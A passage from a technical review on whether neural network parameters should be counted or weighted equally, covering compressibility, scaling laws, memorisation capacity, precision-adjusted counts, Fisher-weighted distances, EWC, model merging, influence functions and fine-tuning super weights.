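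The coefficient may still be useful for predicting how far a model can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the number of bits per weight needed to keep the loss within ε of its minimum:

bits per weight ≈ (κ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Halving ε therefore requires κ/d more bits per weight. If the data determine every parameter, κ/d is one half, which agrees with the rule that one extra bit per weight divides the squared rounding error by four. If the data determine only half the parameters, κ/d is one quarter.

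Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many training checkpoints, they found the coarsest rounding that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. The precision required grew linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training, with an R² of 0.98. But both quantities rose during training, so any other measure that rose steadily would also correlate with precision. The fits also exclude some checkpoints. A loss increase of 0.5 raises perplexity by 65%, far more than most users would accept.

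Ji and colleagues tested whether the coefficient could rank the parts of a model. On artificial bracket strings, their estimates for Pythia-1B's 144 attention heads and MLPs had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage from deleting each part. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The estimates also did not add up exactly, as the joint estimate for the first layer's eight heads was 5.8% lower than the sum of their separate estimates.

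*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that the volume itself is more useful than its exponent for comparing unrelated networks. If one network has V(ε) = ε and another has V(ε) = ε/1,000, their exponents are equal, but the first has a thousand times as many nearby solutions. The paper's method needs fewer samples than estimating the exponent does, and it can measure changes in predictions instead of loss, so the network need not be at a minimum.

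### Generalisation bounds from resettable layers

Another argument for a smaller count comes from the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues reset trained layers to their starting values. A generalisation bound is a guarantee about a model's error on new data, calculated from its training error. In bounds based on counting parameters, the guarantee is

error on new data ≤ training error + B(m, n)

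where B is a penalty that grows with the number of parameters m and shrinks with the number of examples n. Suppose that resetting a fraction ρ of the weights raises the training error by at most ε. The reset weights have the random values they had before training, so they contain no information about the data and cannot have overfitted to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove them from the count:

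error of the reset model on new data ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n)

This count can leave out weights that are still necessary, as the later layers of Zhang and colleagues' digit network showed.

The bound is also limited to the reset model, whereas most people want to use the trained one. The layers to reset must be chosen before seeing the training data, because otherwise the choice would carry information from that data. Zhang and colleagues reply that the pattern of resettable layers is regular enough to predict from a network's design, and that trying K guesses adds only a term of order log K. The bound also requires ρ to be the share of weights that tolerate resetting together, which in ResNet-152 was smaller than the share that tolerated it one block at a time.

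Even a large ρ may not make the guarantee informative. If the penalty is simplified to √(m/n), a network with one million weights and 50,000 training images has a penalty of 4.47, or 1.41 if 90% of the weights can be reset. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither guarantee rules out any error rate. Researchers call such bounds vacuous, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on counting usually are. They add that most of the alternatives proposed for deep networks at the time gave even worse values than counting.

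### Where equal counting works

The raw count predicts a language model's loss well. The Chinchilla scaling law, from 2022, gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where the other letters are fitted constants. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, fitted it to Llama-style models and found a ≈ 0.30. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the first term by 19%. The law does not distinguish between the weights, although a few of them may be indispensable.

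Storage capacity also grows roughly in proportion to the raw parameter count. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. A token drawn evenly from 2,048 possibilities contains 11 bits of information. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, specifying the token takes only 2 more bits, so the model has stored 9. They added up the stored bits across the dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing. They estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

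The figure is an average, and it varied with the shape of the network. In models trained with 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per weight, with a mean of 3.51. Training with 32-bit numbers doubled the memory for each weight but raised the mean by only 9%, to 3.83.

Other experiments give different averages. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels, and the total information stored again grew almost linearly with the number of parameters. The average therefore depends on the training procedure and the type of data. This matters for *Incompressible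 Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they store. If a model stored 1 bit per parameter and the estimate assumed 2, the model would appear half its real size.

Basareh and colleagues dispute the linear relationship. They trained one-layer transformers on between 45 and 49,920 random facts and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise each set. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, F, so the number of weights in the attention and MLP matrices grew as (log F)². They suggest that earlier studies found a linear relationship because their training runs were too short and their settings were not tuned enough.

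That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation. In these experiments the number of entities grew with the number of facts, so the table grew roughly as F log F. The table must also hold most of the information, because each weight has a fixed number of bits and (log F)² weights cannot store F independent facts once F is large. The disagreement with the linear result is largely about which parameters to count. Counting all the weights brings the two results close together, since naming one of F possible answers takes about log₂ F bits and F facts therefore need F log F bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives the same growth for facts stored in MLPs.

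### Why an average predicts well when weights differ

The average number of bits stored per weight can accurately predict the totals for models of different sizes even if individual weights differ greatly, as long as the mix of weights stays the same. Suppose that 20% of a model's weights store 14 bits each and the other 80% store 1 bit each. The average is 0.2 · 14 + 0.8 · 1 = 3.6 bits, so a model with ten million weights stores 36 million bits, and one with twenty million weights and the same mix stores 72 million. Real networks often store information in combinations of weights, so assigning bits to individual weights is a simplification, but the prediction holds as long as the average is stable.

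The prediction fails when the mix of weights changes. If an engineer deletes five million of the 1-bit weights from the smaller model, the model still stores 31 million bits, or 6.2 for each remaining weight. The prediction is 36 million bits from the original count and 18 million from the new one, and both are wrong. The same problem affects the proposal to count a half-pruned Llama-2-70B as a 35-billion-parameter model. Scaling laws describe models trained at their full size, and a pruned model has a different mix of weights from one that was small from the start.

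Counting every parameter equally is therefore sensible when comparing the loss or total capacity of models from one family, with similar designs and training. The success of this method does not show that the weights contribute equally.

### Adjusting the count for precision

Lower precision changes how much an average weight can contribute, so several scaling laws replace the parameter count N with an effective count. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) does this for models trained with 3- to 12-bit weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) multiplies N by a function that rises with the average number of bits per weight and levels off at 1. A function of this shape, such as 1 − e^(−bits/2), would count a weight as 0.63 of a parameter at 2 bits, 0.86 at 4 bits and 0.98 at 8 bits.

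*QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier for each precision and finds that 4-bit models offer the best trade-off between size and loss, slightly ahead of 3-bit models. *Quartet* (2025) applies one multiplier to the parameter count, for the precision used to compute the model's output, and another to the amount of training data.

Chen and colleagues found that a multiplier depending only on precision is too simple. In 268 training runs that stored weights, activations or both in 4 bits, the loss caused by low precision grew with the number of training tokens. They therefore add a separate term to the Chinchilla law. For models with both weights and activations in 4 bits, it is

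extra loss = 0.158 · D^0.0745 · (log₂ G)^0.778 / N^0.219

where G is the number of values that share one grid spacing. The law also predicted the results for a larger model, with 973 million parameters, that they had not used in the fit. Their constants make it possible to work out how many full-precision parameters a 4-bit model is worth. The table does this for groups of 128.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss | Equivalent share of parameters |
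|---|---|---|---|
| 74 million | 100 billion | 0.090 | 75% |
| 595 million | 10 billion | 0.048 | 75% |
| 595 million | 100 billion | 0.057 | 71% |

The same 4-bit model is worth fewer parameters after longer training, possibly because its weights then have more information to hold.

The number format may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that laws fitted to evenly spaced grids describe floating-point formats poorly. Floating-point grids are finer near zero, so their rounding error is roughly proportional to the size of the weight. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which fixed-size errors reduce the effective number of parameters but proportional errors do not. However, Chen and colleagues found that their law for evenly spaced 4-bit grids also predicted the trend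 for 4-bit floating point, so the difference may be small at that precision.

All these adjustments discount every weight in a model equally, so they don't identify the weights that need more bits. A law based on average precision cannot distinguish a good allocation of bits from a bad one, for example the best from the worst of those Misra and colleagues compared.

Mixture-of-experts models have a total parameter count and a smaller active count. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs and limits how much information it can store, while the active count largely determines the computation per token. A scaling law for such models therefore needs at least the total and the active share. Counting active parameters weights parameters unequally, but by how often the model uses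 an expert, not by how much damage removing that expert would do. Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts add almost nothing to either count.

### Distances between models

The choice between equal and unequal weighting also arises when comparing two sets of weights. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences δᵢ. A Fisher-weighted distance uses

δᵀFδ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For small changes, half this quantity approximates the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, the relationship on which Ji and colleagues base their measurements. It is therefore a natural choice when "distance" should mean a difference in behaviour.

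A network with two neurons and two weights shows the difference:

y = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

Suppose w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the input x is 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1 in the other. The weight w₁ affects the output only when x = 1, and w₂ only when x = −1. If the model treats errors in y as normally distributed with variance 1, F has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table compares this network with three others.

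| Weights of the other network | Squared Euclidean distance | Fisher-weighted distance | Actual mean squared change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, −1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, −3) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (−1, 2) | 18 | 9 | 0 |

The network in the first row is much closer to the original in Euclidean distance than the network in the second row, but its outputs differ from the original's about six times as much. Only the Fisher-weighted distance reflects this larger difference in outputs.

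Both distances fail in the last row, where they rank the network as the most distant even though swapping the two weights only reorders the neurons and leaves the function unchanged. Fisher weighting cannot correct this error because F describes only the region near the original weights. The 11,008 neurons in a Llama-7B MLP can also be reordered freely without changing the output, provided that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together. Two models trained separately will almost certainly have different orders. Rotating the residual stream can also put two models that compute the same function far apart.

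One remedy is to match each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other before measuring the distance. This is usually unnecessary for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because their neurons tend to stay in the same positions, as the super weight of Mistral-7B did.

Even with the neurons matched, a Fisher-weighted distance is reliable only when the weights differ slightly. Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one component of Pythia-1B at a time in random directions. When the typical movement was 2.5% of a weight's usual size, the Fisher approximation matched the average change in predictions to within 0.04%. At 20%, in about half the cases, some of the random changes altered the predictions by more than the limits the researchers had set. For larger differences, it is safer to run both models on the same text and compare their predicted probabilities,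 which do not depend on the order of the neurons or the choice of axes.

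## Weighting parameters in training, model merging and data attribution

Engineers can use a Fisher-weighted distance to compare two finished models, or add it to the loss during training, where it penalises changes to the weights that an old task depends on. Researchers also use Fisher information or curvature to average models and to estimate which training examples shaped an output. Each of these methods has a simpler version that treats all parameters equally, so the weighting is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

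### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually loses much of its ability at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit this. After a network has learned task A, EWC trains it on task B by minimising

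L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A, Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal Fisher information on A's data, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with Fᵢ = 9 away from wᵢ* adds nine times the penalty of moving one with Fᵢ = 1 the same distance.

EWC assumes that a good solution for B lies near the one for A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this likely in a large network, because many settings of the weights perform equally well. EWC also assumes that the loss on A is nearly quadratic and that the weights don't interact. The last assumption can fail badly. In the two-weight example from the section on pruning, the Hessian has 2 on the diagonal and 1.9 off it. If that network is at a minimum, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 increases the loss by only 0.1, while raising both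 by 1 increases it by 3.9. A diagonal penalty with λ = 1 is 2 for either change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on three digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With no penalty for changing its weights, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, it learned the new task and kept the old ones. They also trained networks on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total score across the ten games stayed below 1. A single network trained with EWC learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks.

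One test of the Fisher estimates added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly moved weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread equally over all weights, so the estimates did identify less important weights. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, was just as harmful as the low-Fisher noise. The estimates therefore understated the importance of some weights.

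Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, tested the equal penalty more fairly by tuning the strength of both penalties. They trained a small network on five pairs of digits in sequence (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. In the first column, the network is given the pair each image comes from. In the second, it isn't given the pair and must classify the digit only as the first or second of its pair. In the third, it must identify the digit.

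| Method | Pair known | First or second of pair | Any of ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.46 | 55.16 | 19.71 |
| Equal penalty | 98.18 | 66.00 | 22.52 |
| EWC | 97.70 | 58.85 | 19.80 |
| Mixing in stored old images | 99.40 | 95.16 | 90.78 |

The equal penalty did at least as well as EWC in every column, although the difference in the first is within the variation between runs. A network that recognised only the final pair would score about 20% in the last column. The first three rows use Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Plain gradient descent without any penalty scored 97.98% in the first column, so changing the optimiser helped about as much as adding EWC. Storing about 1,100 old images worked far better in the two harder settings, and took no more extra memory than a version of EWC that was also tested.

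Part of the problem may be how researchers estimate the Fisher information. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that the original paper used the true Fisher but didn't specify how it was calculated. Many later studies use the empirical Fisher instead. According to *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026), this means that examples the model fits well add almost nothing to the penalty, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

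For instance, if a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of p, the example contributes (1 − p)² to the empirical Fisher information for the logit and p(1 − p) to the true Fisher information.

| Probability of the right answer | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The empirical version counts the uncertain example 2,500 times as much as the confident one, and the true version 25 times as much. Wiest reports that versions of EWC without this flaw matched or improved on the original in tasks ranging from image classification to forecasting.

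*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied EWC to a large image classifier learning 100 classes in ten steps, and compared several ways of computing the Fisher information.

| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.99 |
| Fisher computed once, before training | 83.87 |
| Separate Fisher for each of the two small matrices that training changes | 86.41 |
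| Fisher for the product of those matrices, updated after each step | 87.91 |

The true Fisher gave 88.28%, slightly better than the empirical version in the table's last row, and worked best with λ = 10⁵ instead of 10⁷. On three other image datasets, that empirical version beat training without a penalty by 4 to 20 points. The table shows that the choice of Fisher estimate matters, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test a penalty that weights all parameters equally, so their results don't show that unequal weights were necessary.

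Such large values of λ cast doubt on evidence that EWC is less sensitive to λ than an equal penalty. Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found this in a small experiment on photographs, where the two methods gave similar results. They tried no value of λ above 10 for EWC. Fisher values are often tiny, so the penalty may have been too weak to have any effect, which would also explain the low sensitivity. Training without a penalty gave similar results too. All the results come from one random seed.

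Limiting changes to a network's weights doesn't necessarily preserve what the network computes. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026), language models learned English and then a second language, with or without elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The Fisher-weighted movement of the parameters was consistent with the EWC penalty having restrained them. But the average similarity between the transformer layers' activations and those of the English model differed by less than 0.001 with and without EWC. *From Weights to Features* (2026) attributes the problem to penalising changes in individual weights, because a single weight takes part in many concepts. Its method instead penalises changes in learned features of the activations, and allows small changes without penalty.

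The penalty also protects only the weights that matter for the data used to estimate Fisher information. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) estimated it from MMLU's exam questions to protect a language model's knowledge. A weight that matters only for writing dialogue could have a low score on those questions, and EWC would then do little to stop it changing.

### Fisher merging

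Engineers often merge models fine-tuned from the same starting point by averaging their weights. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, proposed giving a model more say over the weights that matter most to it:

w_j = Σ_m λ_m F_mj w_mj / Σ_m λ_m F_mj

Here w_mj is the value of weight j in model m, F_mj is its Fisher information, and λ_m is the overall importance of model m. Suppose two equally important models have values of 0.2 and 1.0 for the same weight, with Fisher information of 9 and 1. The merged value is (9 · 0.2 + 1 · 1.0)/10 = 0.28, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. If the damage to each model is its Fisher information times the squared change in the weight, the total damage is 9 · 0.4² + 1 · 0.4² = 1.60 for the plain average and 0.58 for the weighted one.

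The formula treats each model as the centre of a bell curve and ignores interactions between weights. The models must also be close together, so Matena and Raffel merged only models that started from the same weights.

They merged five fine-tuned copies of BERT on each of three language datasets, and Fisher merging did significantly better than plain averaging every time. It performed about as well as running all five copies and averaging their predictions, which takes five times as much computation. They also averaged an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning. With the mixture that worked best on new kinds of image, Fisher merging was about one percentage point more accurate than plain averaging on the original kind.

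It is less clear that Fisher merging works because it measures curvature. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) found that the empirical Fisher gave better merges than the true Fisher, which is the better-founded estimate of curvature. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), the best weights came from the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. These weights take no extra computation and gave considerably better merged models than Fisher merging, although performance could suffer if the models had not finished training. A weighting can therefore be useful for merging even if it poorly estimates how much the loss would rise when parameters change.

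### Dropping most fine-tuning changes at random

Other merging methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which sets a fraction p of these changes, chosen at random, to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. It therefore needs no importance scores. With p = 0.9, DARE removes 90% of the changes and multiplies the rest by ten. In the paper's tests, every layer's activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the original fine-tuned model. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) describes DARE as removing 90% or even 99% of the changes without loss of performance.

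This works because random errors largely average out over many weights. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs and the change to each weight adds 0.001 to its output, for a total of 4.096.

| Share of changes dropped | Expected total, no rescaling | Expected total, rescaled | Typical error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.41 | 4.10 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4.10 | 0.64 |

Nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect disappears without rescaling, but with it the typical error is about 5% of the total when 90% of the changes are dropped and 16% when 99% are. The relative error would be larger if contributions of opposite sign partly cancelled. In experiments on real models, leaving out rescaling usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as the share of dropped changes grew.

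DARE's success is compatible with the existence of super weights, because when DARE drops a change, the weight returns to its value before fine-tuning, not to zero. The result shows that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, but the original weights can still differ greatly in importance. If dropping 90% of the changes at random already preserves a fine-tuned model, an importance score can improve on random selection only at higher drop rates or when several models' changes interfere with one another.

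Several methods use the size of the changes to limit such interference. TIES deletes the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where models changed the same weight in opposite directions. DELLA modifies DARE so that a change's size affects its chance of being dropped. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, lists TIES, DARE and DELLA among its developers' merging techniques.

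Size-based selection has not consistently beaten simpler methods. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) rates DARE combined with TIES highly but notes that plain averaging can work better in some configurations. In preliminary tests for *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026), TIES alone never produced usable output. The paper tentatively attributes this to instability in how TIES resolves opposite changes.

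These comparisons provide little evidence about Fisher merging, because newer studies often omit it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, covers three methods that do not use Fisher information: TIES, Model Stock, and Task Arithmetic, which adds the models' changes to the original weights.

### Influence functions

Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, which is far too slow for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

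change in test loss ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the test case and on the removed example, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing one example leaves a gradient of −g_train, and if the loss is quadratic, moving the weights by H⁻¹g_train takes them to the new minimum. Multiplying that movement by g_test gives the change in the test loss. The unweighted alternative leaves out H⁻¹ and multiplies the two gradients.

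A model with two weights shows why the division by curvature is necessary. It predicts w₁ for every common item and w₂ for every rare one. Training minimises half the sum of squared errors over 100 common items and 4 rare ones, so each weight becomes the mean of its group and the curvatures are 100 and 4. In each group, one item lies 1 above the mean. The table compares how far the mean falls when that item is removed with three estimates of the fall.

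| | Common item | Rare item |
|---|---|---|
| Actual movement after removal | 0.010 | 0.333 |
| Gradient divided by curvature | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| Gradient alone | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by curvature | 100 | 4 |

Only dividing the gradient by curvature gives roughly the right answer. The gradient alone gives the two items equal scores, and multiplying it by curvature reverses their order. A weight with low curvature depends on little data, so each example has more influence on it.

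The advantage is less certain in a large network, which may not be at a minimum and whose Hessian researchers have to approximate, for example with K-FAC. In nearly flat directions, dividing by the curvature gives very large values. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every curvature first, but the result then depends on the constant. Adding 10 in the example would change the estimates to 0.009 and 0.071, reducing their ratio from 25 to about 8. To test whether the weighting helps in a real network, a researcher would have to retrain the network without selected examples and compare the weighted and unweighted estimates with the actual changes.

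### The same curvature, used in opposite directions

EWC and influence functions treat curvature consistently, even though EWC multiplies by it and influence functions divide by it. Suppose task B's loss has gradient gᵢ with respect to weight i. The EWC penalty balances this gradient once the weight has moved by −gᵢ/(λFᵢ). Multiplying the penalty by the curvature Fᵢ therefore divides the movement by Fᵢ. The table compares two weights with curvatures of 9 and 1, taking λ = 1 and gradients of size 1.

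| Quantity | Curvature 9 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC penalty for moving by 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance moved under EWC | 0.11 | 1 |
| Movement estimated by influence functions | 0.11 | 1 |
| Share in a Fisher-weighted average of the two | 90% | 10% |
| Bits under the allocation rule, if the average is 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The first weight is more important than the second in every row, but its number is nine times as large in some rows and a ninth as large in others, and it gets one and a half times as many bits. A weight's importance therefore doesn't determine by itself whether it should get a larger or smaller number. That also depends on whether the number represents the penalty for changing the weight, the size of the change, or a share of a fixed resource.

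### Training only the super weights

If a few weights have an outsized effect on a model's output, fine-tuning only those weights might be an efficient way to adapt the model. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B with about 2,250 training questions from ARC-Easy, where random guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

They compared it with LoRA, which keeps the original matrix fixed and adds a low-rank update

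ΔW = (α/r) · BA

where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the width of the two small matrices B and A. With r = 8, a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 needs only 32,768 trainable numbers, but the update can alter all 4.2 million weights.

| What training changes | Trained parameters | OLMo-1B (%) | OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 | 73.3 |
| Super-weight coordinates | 100 | 25.30 | 26.3 |
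| Super-weight coordinates | 4,096 | 26.30 | 26.1 |
| 4,096 such coordinates and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59 | 26.1 |
| Random positions in the down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18 | not tested |
| Low-rank update of the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77 | not tested |
| Low-rank update of the attention matrices (OLMo-1B count) | 2.1 million | 66.88 | 77.3 |

Training the super-weight coordinates reduced both models to chance accuracy, while training the same number of random positions slightly improved the smaller model. Results were similar on Winogrande, a two-option test, but LoRA did less well. OLMo-1B scored 61.6% before training, 50.7% after training 1,000 super-weight coordinates, and 59.6% after a LoRA update with 4,096 trainable numbers.

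Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a parameter can be important without being trainable in isolation. They argue that changing super weights in isolation disrupts their relationship with the frozen weights around them, whereas LoRA coordinates changes across a whole layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random positions were just as isolated, so they also propose that large weights and activations produce large gradients, which cause destructive updates.

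The random control used a single seed on one model. The 38-point gap between it and the super-weight coordinates is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, since LoRA's accuracy on OLMo-1B had a standard deviation of only 0.45 points over ten seeds. But the control doesn't establish whether LoRA is better than random sparse training, because its accuracy lies between the 66.88% reported for LoRA in the table and the 62.90% average of the ten LoRA runs. For OLMo-7B, the ten-seed average was 66.05%, below the model's 73.3% before training with LoRA. The claim that LoRA succeeds on the larger model therefore depends on the single-run results.

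It is also unclear which weights Subramanian and colleagues trained. In describing their method, they say they ranked weights by magnitude across all the matrices, but in discussing limitations, they say they used the coordinates Yu and colleagues had found through activation spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and Subramanian and colleagues found 58 positions in their own search for spikes, so at least some of the 100 to 8,192 trained coordinates must have come from another source. If that source was the magnitude ranking, the random control is not well matched either, because only 52 of the model's 100 largest weights are in down matrices. The experiment would then test the training of large weights in general, most of which are not super weights.

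The test with neighbours adds the weights in adjacent rows and columns of the matrix, on the theory that a super weight needs its local context. But the order of MLP neurons is arbitrary, so adjacent columns of a down matrix have no special relationship. The added weights are therefore close to a random selection, and the test provides little evidence about whether context matters.

The collapse could also have come from steps that were too large. Subramanian and colleagues report training runs only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They used a variant of Adam, which typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Three passes through the training questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, enough to move a weight by up to about 0.04. The super-weight coordinates had an average size of 0.206 and changed by 8% on average and 31% at most.

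Changing a weight by a given amount affects the output much more when the weight's input is large. In a small Qwen model, Subramanian and colleagues found that the outlying activations in some layers averaged 40 to 50 times the typical size. A learning rate that suits random positions could therefore be far too high for weights on such inputs. One run fits this explanation particularly well. When they trained 4,096 coordinates and their neighbours in OLMo-1B, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, a common sign that the steps are too large. In the runs without neighbours, the training loss fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply, which is also consistent with overfitting.

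Their curvature measurements support the step-size explanation only weakly. Their theory predicts that curvature at a super weight grows with the square of its input's relative size. In the Qwen model, the median ratio of curvature at candidate super weights to curvature at random weights was 0.86, though the highest was 74.5. Most candidates were therefore not unusually sensitive, but a few very sensitive weights could still ruin a model if training moved them too far.

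Other results suggest that important weights can tolerate some change. Qin and colleagues' critical neurons still worked when their activations were reduced by a fifth. An average change of 8% in one or two super weights would probably not cause a collapse by itself, so the damage more likely comes from many large weights changing together. Even changing many large weights is not always harmful, since Yin and colleagues trained only the largest tenth of RoBERTa's weights on simpler tasks without losing performance.

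Repeating the experiment at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ would show whether the step size caused the failure. A second control could train random weights that multiply equally large inputs, to separate the effect of a weight's importance from the effect of its input. Training only the selected large weights failed at one learning rate where training random ones worked, but this doesn't show that super weights are untrainable.

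Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether LoRA depends on updating particular positions. They froze the 1,000 positions where a trained LoRA update was largest and trained again. On OLMo-1B, accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing. The largest changes in an update are therefore not essential, which agrees with the results of DARE.

In another test, they blocked LoRA's updates in the attention matrices at positions whose row and column numbers matched those of super weights in the down matrices. In OLMo-1B this froze 6.8% of LoRA's parameters, yet eight of ten seeds gave the same predictions as before on all 2,376 test questions. Freezing so many parameters would normally change at least a few answers, so the restriction may not have worked as intended.

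### Choosing layers and directions to train

LoRA can weight layers unequally by giving them different ranks. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 method that sets these ranks according to importance scores. If LoRA updates two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices at rank 8 each, it trains 65,536 numbers in total. Ranks of 12 and 4 give the same total, but let the first matrix change in more directions and the second in fewer. A fair test of unequal ranks compares them with equal ranks that have the same total.

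EWC restricts changes to weights that are important for an old task, whereas adaptive ranks are meant to give more freedom to the layers where change would most help a new task. A layer could matter for both tasks, in which case the two methods would have opposing effects on it.

Some fine-tuning methods train very few parameters without identifying which weights are important. Subramanian and colleagues describe 2021 work in which researchers trained RoBERTa, a model with about 125 million weights, by adjusting a small set of numbers, each of which moved many weights together along a random direction. About 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one language task, and about 1,600 were enough on another.

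A 2026 paper by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, goes further. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, the method changes a matrix by

ΔW = U(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

The matrices U and V come from a singular value decomposition of the trained weights, and the matrices Pᵢ are random. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes only the 13 numbers vᵢ, while all of these matrices stay fixed. Each vᵢ can shift every weight in the matrix, so the method trains 13 directions rather than 13 individual weights.

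Its success with so few parameters is compatible with the failure of super-weight training, because the two experiments differ in task, training signal and kind of update. The result also doesn't establish whether some directions are better than others. The random matrices suggest that the exact choice of directions matters little, but U and V depend on the trained weights and may favour directions the model already uses. Replacing U and V with random matrices of the same shape, while keeping the size of the updates equal, would show whether deriving them from the trained weights helps.
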